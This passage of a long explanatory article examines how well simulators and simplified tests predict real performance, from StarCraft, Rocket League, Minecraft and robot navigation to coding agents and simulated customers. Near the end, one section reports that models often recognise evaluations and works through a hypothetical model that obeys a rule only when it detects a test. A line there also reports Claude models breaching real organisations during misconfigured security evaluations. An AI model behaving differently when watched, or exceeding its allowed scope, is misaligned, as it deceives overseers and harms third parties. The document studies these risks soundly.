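| Training time for level 7 | 94.5 hours | 1.08 hours |
| Training steps for level 7 | 22.7 million | 1.45 million |
| Games won at level 7 | 93% | 99% |
| Games won at level 8 | 74% | 95% |
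| Games won at level 9 | 71% | 94% |
| Games won at level 10 | 43% | 90% |

Training time fell by a factor of about 87 and the number of steps by a factor of about 16. Much of the remaining saving came from running steps in the simple model, which is far faster than the game. The two methods also differ in their networks and rewards, so the simple model may not account for the whole saving.

Liu and colleagues estimate the saving with a formula. If the model runs M times as fast as the game, and 1/K of the training steps still have to take place in the game, the new training time is roughly

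T_new ≈ (1/M + 1/K) × T_old.

With M = 100 and K = 10, training takes 11% of the original time. Making the model another ten times faster would only reduce this to 10.1%. Beyond a certain point, making the model more useful, so that less training is needed in the game, helps more than making it faster.

Three programmers and a StarCraft expert also spent three days writing the model. Liu and colleagues count this as 72 hours and compare it with methods that need 24 hours per training run, so their approach saves time from the fourth run onward. Counting each person's time separately would raise the number of runs needed, but researchers often repeat training dozens of times to find good settings.

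### Missing rules and wrong constants

To find out how much detail the model needed, Liu and colleagues built four versions. The simplest had only the combat rules, and the others added the rules for logistics, production and resources in turn. Each addition made the model harder to learn in but made later learning in the real game easier, so some of the time saved by starting in a very simple model is lost in the real game.

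Wrong constants did much less harm. Liu and colleagues changed the damage that units deal and the income from each worker, and report only a small effect. In the 2017 SparCraft experiments, by contrast, setting one weapon-range constant to zero ruined every fight. This is probably because Portfolio Greedy Search relied on exact distances, which a policy that decides when to build and attack doesn't need. Such a policy can also correct what it learned from wrong constants by training further in the real game, while Portfolio Greedy Search had no further training.

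### Training in the real engine from the start

Researchers can avoid errors in a simulator's rules by training only in the real game. Usunier and colleagues did this for Brood War combat in 2016, and much of their paper deals with how to learn from a game that produces data so slowly. Reinforcement learning programs usually explore by choosing some actions at random. In a fight, random orders scatter the units, which then die before the program has learned anything useful.

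Usunier and colleagues instead made small random changes to part of the neural network at the start of each fight and kept them until the end. The units then followed one variation of the policy, and the result of the fight showed whether that variation was an improvement. The rest of the network learned by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors.

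They also had the units choose their commands one at a time, each taking into account the commands already chosen. With ten options each, 15 marines require 150 evaluations this way instead of 10^15. The reward was the damage dealt minus the damage taken, scaled to the number of units still alive. Without this scaling, the large exchanges of fire at the start would have dominated the learning.

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, shows how much computing this approach can require for a full game. It learned first from recorded human games of StarCraft II and then by playing against other versions of itself. Liu and colleagues report that this training took 44 days on 12,000 processor cores and 384 graphics processors. They trained their own agent on 48 cores and four graphics processors. The results are not equivalent, though, because AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank for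 human players, while their agent was trained to beat the built-in AI.

Even a policy trained in the real engine can fail against an opponent unlike those it trained with. Liu and colleagues' agent beat a human novice 5–0 and a Gold-ranked player 4–1, but they had asked both players not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, because the agent had never faced this tactic in training. They also fixed the game's random seed, so both bases were always in the same places. Usunier and colleagues warn that their policies can become too specialised to a given number of units, so they also tested them in fights with other army sizes.

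### Rocket League with approximate physics

The Thought-Game leaves out almost all physics. A substitute for Rocket League, a football game played with rocket-powered cars, needs more of it, because the result of a shot depends on where and how fast the car hits the ball. The original game runs only in real time, at 120 steps a second, so Pleines, Ramthun and colleagues rebuilt much of it in Unity, a general-purpose game engine. Their version ran at about 950 steps a second (*On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

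To compare the two programs, they gave both the same inputs and tracked the car and the ball, much as Schneider and Buro had replayed their duel in StarCraft. A bouncing ball behaved almost identically in both. When a car struck the ball, the average position error was several hundred times as large, probably because a small error in the car's speed changes the point of contact and sends the ball in a different direction.

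Pleines and colleagues trained a goalkeeper and a striker separately in Unity and ran both in Rocket League without further training. The goalkeeper saved nearly every shot, and the striker scored about 75% of the time. They then repeated the training with some or all of their physics adjustments turned off. The goalkeeper still saved nearly every shot in the real game without any of the adjustments, but the striker's performance collapsed when they removed even one.

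A goalkeeper only has to touch the ball, while a striker has to send it in the right direction. The same simulator was therefore good enough for the goalkeeper's task but useless for the striker's. No one could have predicted this from the error in ball positions without knowing the task. Neither task included an opposing player, so the results are weak evidence about a full match.

### Models learned from recordings

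Researchers can train a neural network to predict how the game will change and use it as the substitute, instead of writing one by hand. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this for Minecraft, a game of mining and building in a world of blocks. They trained a model on recorded videos, only some of which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to imitate the recorded players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, without playing the real game during training.

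Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain a diamond in the real Minecraft game after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so a model whose errors kept growing would be of little use. But an agent needs only a few successes to be the first, so the result shows that such a transfer is possible, not that it is reliable.

Several features of the method limit the effect of model errors. The network predicts each new picture directly, because the usual alternative let small errors build up over long runs. Hafner and colleagues also add slight noise to the earlier pictures, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in its own predictions. Reinforcement learning starts from recorded situations, and a penalty limits how far the policy moves from the recorded players' behaviour. The penalty probably also keeps the policy away from situations that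 were not in the model's training data, but it may rule out good plans that do not appear in the recordings.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer also found diamonds, using up to 100 million steps in the real game. If its policy exploited an error in the model, further play in the real game could expose the error. Dreamer 4 had no such check because it didn't play the real game during training.

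Learned models of StarCraft II have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained a network on games in which the agent acted at random, and its predictions already had large errors five steps ahead. Policies trained in a more elaborate learned model also did badly, even after the researchers used the improving policy to collect new data. One problem was that random play rarely reaches the situations that matter in a good game.

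Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, used better data and gave their model an easier task. They used games between a scripted agent and the built-in AI to train StarWM, a language model (a network that predicts text), to describe the game five seconds ahead. The table compares StarWM with a forecast that repeats the current state. Lower numbers are better throughout.

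| Error five seconds ahead | Repeating the current state | StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals, relative error | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Gas, relative error | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Progress of construction and training, percentage points | 24.81 | 0.43 |
| Number and position of own units and buildings | 8.37 | 3.46 |
| Number and position of enemy units and buildings | 16.13 | 18.09 |

StarWM predicts the player's own economy well because the economy follows fixed rules and the player's own orders. Its predictions of enemy positions are less accurate than simply assuming that nothing changes. The opponent's choices and the fog of war make those positions hard to forecast, and would do so even for an exact game engine.

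StarWM still improved play. A second language model proposes an action, StarWM predicts its consequences, and the second model confirms or changes its choice. This raised the win rate against the built-in AI by 30 percentage points at level 5, 15 at level 6 and 30 at level 7. In one example, the agent wanted to build a supply depot, which raises the population limit. StarWM predicted that the depot would use up most of the agent's minerals while there was still plenty of room for more units, so the agent trained a worker instead. If most of the gain comes from decisions like this one, the poor forecasts of enemy positions may not matter much. However, the tests used the same kind of opponent as the training data, and a human opponent might exploit these errors more.

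### Simulators written by language models

Language models can also write a simulator as code. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a model the rules of a board or card game and some sample games. The model writes a Python program that lists the legal moves and calculates the result of each, and a tree search uses the program to plan. The method needs no training for each new game, but it depends on the code being correct. The method in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which gets smaller models to write such programs, also depends on the code being correct.

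The usual test is to play random games and check that the program predicts every move correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a program can pass this test and still lose. Aguilar Martín gave a small board game a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could score 100% on the test if the rule decided none of the sampled games.

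To measure the harm, he ran 4,800 games with a hand-made copy of the faulty program. A planner using it scored 0.404 against a planner with the correct rules, compared with 0.495 when both had the correct rules. Yet the faulty program was right for more than 98% of the states the planner visited.

Aguilar Martín expresses the danger of relying on such a test as

danger = c × (1 − r)^N,

where c is the loss in score from the missing rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of games in the test. Here c is 0.091 and r is 0.025. A test of 20 games misses the rule about 60% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.055. With 100 games, the chance of missing it falls to about 8% and the expected loss to 0.007. But if a rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, a test of 100 games would miss it 99% of the time.

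Giving the language models more sample games did not help. They translated the rules they were given into code but did not work out the missing rule from examples, even when the examples were chosen to show it.

Testing with better play was more effective. In another small game, which Aguilar Martín designed for this test, a program with a deliberate error about hidden information passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every real one. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent planner exposed the error. That planner used the correct rules, which a programmer may not have for a game like StarCraft. But Brood War programmers could do something similar by taking the plans a search chooses and running them in the real engine.

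### The same game through a camera and a joystick

With Atari games, researchers can change the interface without changing the rules. They normally train agents in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console and pauses until the agent acts. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) kept the emulator but showed its picture on a screen. A camera films the screen and a robot moves a real joystick, while the game runs without pausing for each action.

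The system takes about 165 milliseconds to react to a picture, or roughly ten frames at 60 frames a second, not counting the time the agent spends choosing an action. An agent trained in an emulator that waits for it would never have had to allow for this delay. Javed and colleagues trained their agents on the robot from the start and left transfer from the emulator for later work.

They did test a much smaller change, training each policy on one robot for six hours and then moving it to another robot of identical design. The policies did worse in all six games, and the drop was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved toward the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The rules were the same, so slight differences between the robots and their joysticks were enough to cause the drop. Moving from an emulator to a robot would be a larger change and might reduce performance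 more.

### Four ways to reduce the loss

One remedy is system identification, which means fitting the simulator's constants to measurements from the real system. Pleines and colleagues found that their simulated Rocket League cars spun too slowly during one kind of jump with the published limit of 5.5 radians a second. Raising the limit to 7.3 made the simulated jump match the game. Removing any one of their physics adjustments ruined the trained striker's play.

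*KlaskTron* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot that plays a table game. Policies from the simulator failed immediately on the real table because they sent commands that the motors could not carry out. When the team added a model of the motors' response, learned from measurements, the policies worked without further training. This method requires data from the real system, and the fit is reliable only for the kinds of movement in those data. A fitted constant can also hide a missing rule, as SparCraft's move penalty may have hidden the lack of collisions.

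Domain randomisation instead changes the simulator's constants slightly from game to game during training, in the hope that a policy that works with all of them will also work in the real system. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) describes this method for a robot that handles objects. The training varies the physical constants, adds errors to the reported positions of objects and pushes the objects at random. The policy has a memory of recent observations, which it can use to infer the current conditions.

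Without such a memory, the policy has to act safely under all the conditions, which can make it too cautious. Suppose a Dragoon takes 6 frames to start moving in the real game, but training uses delays from 0 to 12 frames. To escape a Zealot in every training game, the Dragoon has to turn back early enough for a 12-frame delay. In the real game, it then retreats 6 frames sooner than it needs to and may give up a shot.

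Randomisation takes extra training and is not always necessary. The *KlaskTron* policies worked on the real table even with randomisation turned off, once the simulator included the fitted motors. Randomisation also cannot add a rule that the simulator lacks. SparCraft does not model collisions, so its marines will walk through one another however much a programmer varies their speeds and ranges.

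Training in several different simulators could help with missing rules, because a trick that depends on an error in only one of them will fail in the others. If a trick has an independent 10% chance of working in each of three simulators, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working in all three. But simulators of the same game often share errors. SparCraft, JarCraft and FAP all let units overlap, so training in all three would not teach a policy to avoid collisions. Using several simulators also multiplies the work of writing and running them, and rewarding a policy only for its worst result among them can make it too cautious.

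The remaining remedy, fine-tuning, continues training in the real environment, so nobody needs to know what is wrong with the simulator. It raised the win rate in Liu and colleagues' experiment from about 50% to nearly 100%, the largest measured gain among these experiments. Javed and colleagues let their agents keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, and performance also improved.

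Fine-tuning can also correct mistakes in how an agent uses the interface. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model play StarCraft II, then trained it on good decisions from games that their system had won. The share of its decisions that the game could carry out rose from 48% to 86% at level 6, and its win rate from 55% to 72%. With 60 games per version, chance could explain the higher win rate, but not the large rise in valid decisions.

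Further training can damage what a policy has already learned, particularly if the real game has inputs that the simulator lacked. When Liu and colleagues added a small map of the battlefield and other new information, they gave these inputs a combined weight of only 0.2 where they joined the trained network, so that the untrained parts would not outweigh the trained ones. Freezing the trained layers and adjusting only the new ones, a common precaution, worked less well for them because the game differed too much from the simulator.

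Fine-tuning also takes time because the real environment is slow, and the policy adapts to whatever opponents it meets there. Its failures during training also have to be safe. A StarCraft bot can lose thousands of games without harming anyone, but a half-trained robot can be dangerous, which is partly why Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 from recordings.

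## Comparisons outside games: how well simplified tests predict deployment

Tests on a real robot are slow and someone has to watch them, so robotics researchers compare most policies in simulators and run only a few on real machines. This works only if the policies that do better in the simulator also do better on the robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested this with nine policies for indoor navigation.

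### A robot in a scanned room

Researchers put cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Each policy then drove the same routes in the simulator and, on a small wheeled robot, in the real room. With three obstacle arrangements, five routes and three attempts at each, every policy made 45 trips in each setting. The real trips took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

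To compare the results, they used the Pearson correlation coefficient. If x_i and y_i are the scores of policy i in the simulator and on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

The coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they show no upward or downward trend.

With settings close to those of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between success rates in the simulator and on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded on almost every simulated trip, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. Portfolio Greedy Search had also scored near the maximum in SparCraft. A second score, which also penalises detours, allowed larger differences between policies and had a correlation of 0.603. Even so, nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed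 order between the simulator and the robot.

Part of the problem was how Habitat treated walls. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle. During training, the policies learned to take shortcuts this way, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. Portfolio Greedy Search had a similar shortcut in SparCraft, which didn't model collisions.

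Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously on the robot, but the average scores they report are less dramatic. On the score that penalises detours, a colour-camera policy trained with sliding reached 0.61 on the robot. Two camera policies trained without sliding reached 0.33 and 0.44, but they were also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding.

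Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of movement error. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the other score, and reduced the reversed pairs from nine to five. Real robots do make movement errors, so the settings that predicted best were not physically accurate. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the errors was wrong. The correlations are rough because there were only nine policies, and a standard 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

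### Ranking policies and predicting their scores

A high correlation means only that the simulated scores rise and fall with the real ones, so the simulated scores can still be wrong. In this invented example, two simulators predict the success rates of four policies.

| | Robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Policy Q | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Policy R | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
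| Policy S | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with the robot | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mean bias | – | +0.25 | 0 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | – | 0 | 0.05 |

Simulator A ranks the policies correctly, but a developer who trusted its scores would expect policy P to succeed more than half the time, when it succeeds one time in ten. Simulator B's errors average out to zero, but it wrongly ranks R above S. Its correlation is still 0.98 because correlation here depends mainly on the wide gap between the two bad policies and the two good ones.

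The last two rows use measures that robotics researchers report alongside the correlation. Mean bias is the average of simulated minus real scores, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses it for simulated surgery. To calculate the rank violation, researchers find the largest difference in real scores between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all policies. A simulator therefore gets only a small penalty for misordering two policies with nearly equal real scores.

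In the navigation study, tuning the simulator brought both its ranking of the policies and their scores closer to the results on the robot. On the measure that penalises detours, the nine policies averaged 0.57 on the robot, 0.67 in the simulator with the competition settings, and 0.52 with the tuned settings.

More recent simulators copy the real scene in greater detail. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built copies of six scenes from short videos and tested policies that follow written instructions, such as to move an object. Each policy ran 20 times per scene on a real robot and 50 times in the copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On Libero, an older hand-built benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the robot and others badly.

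The copies predicted this well only after Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to adapt it to the simulator's images. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again.

A simulator that predicts real results well on average can also fail under particular conditions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies on nine tasks, with 11,800 runs in three simulators and 1,115 on a real robot. It measures how well the simulated and real rankings agree with Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's coefficient calculated from ranks instead of scores. For one simulator, VLA-Arena, the coefficient was 1.0 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0.0 when they changed the lighting or blurred the picture. Each policy had only five real runs for each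 task and type of change, so some of the real rankings may be wrong.

Agreement between simulated and real results can also depend on what researchers measure. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports tests of three robot policies in four matched settings. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success rates but 0.09 for violations of safety rules. The simulator could therefore help identify the most capable policy, but it was nearly useless for finding the one that broke the fewest rules.

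Some tasks have too few real trials to check a simulator well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. For opening and closing things, the correlation was also positive but much less certain.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers usually evaluate AI coding agents with automated tests, which run the code an agent writes and check the results. These tests leave out some of the requirements of a project's maintainers, such as readable code and documentation.

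METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of automated tests with human review. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 real issues from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged none of them ready to add to the projects. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

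Four submissions are too few for a reliable estimate. If half of all code that passes the tests were acceptable, all four submissions would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers.

METR (2026) corrected both weaknesses in a larger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by five models without being told who or what had written them. The submissions were solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and nearly all had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% rate would count as 50%.

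After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still, on average, about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have been merged. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected submission, so the study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code.

METR also estimated how long a task, measured by the time a person needs for it, each model could complete half the time.

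| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests gave every model a higher value than the maintainers' reviews did, and they ranked the models differently. GPT-5 came second in the tests but tied for last in the reviews, where maintainers objected more often to the quality of its code. METR considers the difference in values solid but warns that the individual estimates are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. The difference in ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the difference in values.

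Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change may fail a different but valid solution. METR checked a small sample of 27 issues and found one such case, too few to explain the gap.

### Simulated customers

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents on tasks from an online shop and an airline. A language model usually plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent has left the right entries in the database.

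Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when language models did.

The simulated customers made the task easier by giving more information at the start, staying polite and rarely objecting when the agent made a mistake. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier answered in fragments and needed eight turns, while a simulated customer explained everything in full sentences and needed three. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of those from people.

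More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Telling one model to reveal information gradually and show frustration lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 100, because although some habits became more human, others became less so.

The results from the program that checks the database also differed from people's judgements. Human customers judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. But customers cannot see the database and may leave satisfied even if the agent recorded the wrong refund, so neither judgement is a perfect standard.

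Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at where such errors occur. They ran 115 shop tasks five times with a simulated customer and sorted them into six levels by the agent's success rate, from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted 18 of the tasks, three from each level. To measure the disagreement, Seshadri and colleagues used the calibration error

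E = Σ w_k |h_k − s_k|,

where h_k and s_k are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level k, and w_k is the share of human conversations at that level.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks, about five points below the 50% average over the six simulated levels. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

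Selection may partly explain the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that could solve a task 30% of the time would still fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. Selection cannot explain the shortfall at the 60% level, which is already below the average for all shop tasks. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task can change the result.

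The error also varied with the customer's dialect. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent was also less successful.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of language models can mislead in a way that SparCraft cannot, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

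This experiment measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they then behave differently. If they do, the effect on test results can be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always obeys the rule in those. It will break the rule in only 2% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that 2%, but would not bring it closer to 10%. The uniform politeness of simulated customers might also help a model recognise a test.

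A test can also affect systems outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

### A validation procedure

The studies support a six-step procedure for anyone who wants to rely on a simplified test. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

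1. Run a sample of cases in both settings. Kadian and colleagues did this with robots, and Churchill and colleagues with StarCraft fights. The sample should include plans that fail in the simulator, because it may underrate a good plan, as SparCraft did with the five marines that held their position. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of tasks with people that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. With 20 real runs, a success rate near one half is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, and with 100 runs by about 10. StarCraft researchers can easily run 1,000 fights from the same position, but each robot trip took six minutes, and a customer who has already solved a problem cannot start again without knowing the answer.

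2. Compare the results by type of case and by measure. SparCraft predicted fights between Wraiths much better than crowded fights between marines. METR's gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for one project and 43 for another, and *MANIGUARD* shows that success rates can carry over while safety violations do not. In StarCraft, researchers can list all the unit types. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of customer an agent will meet, so the comparison will always miss some.

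3. Vary the constants that nobody knows exactly. If a plausible change reverses the result, the simulator cannot settle the question. The parameter sweeps in StarCraft and the 22 settings in Habitat both revealed choices that mattered a great deal. For simulated customers, the equivalent is to change the language model that plays them. When Seshadri and colleagues did so, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A weapon's range has one correct value in StarCraft, but customers differ in their patience, so developers need a range of simulated customers instead of one best setting. Domain randomisation uses the same idea in training.

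4. Test the plan or policy that the optimisation produced, and not only fixed scripts. The optimizer's curse makes its simulated score the least trustworthy. Simple scripts would not have shown how far Portfolio Greedy Search could exploit overlapping marines, and a hand-written rule that avoids walls would not have revealed the sliding. Developers should repeat this test after each new round of training, since the new policy may have found a different flaw. With language models, they also need material that resembles real use closely enough that the model cannot easily tell the difference.

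5. Keep some real tests out of the tuning. Kadian and colleagues chose their settings and calculated the improved correlation with the same real trips, so 0.844 is probably somewhat too high. The danger is limited in their case because they tried only 22 settings and had a physical reason to turn off sliding. Jain and colleagues kept the scenes for training apart from those for testing, and Zhou and colleagues recommend separate human conversations for improving a simulator and for evaluating it. Real tests also wear out. Once developers have used the results to change the simulator, they need new ones.

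6. Limit the first deployment and record predicted and actual outcomes. The evidence for this step is mostly indirect. Scott found the errors with spore colonies and medics only after his bot had begun to use the simulator in full games, where mistakes were harmless. Kadian and colleagues stopped each trip after 40 collisions and had a person watch the robot. An agent in customer service could start with small refunds that an employee approves. Its developers should compare the records by type of case: if they predicted 80% success for both refunds and exchanges and observed 95% and 65%, the average would be exactly right and both forecasts wrong by 15 points. They also have to keep comparing, because customers and company policies change, while Brood War bots still play version 1.16.1.
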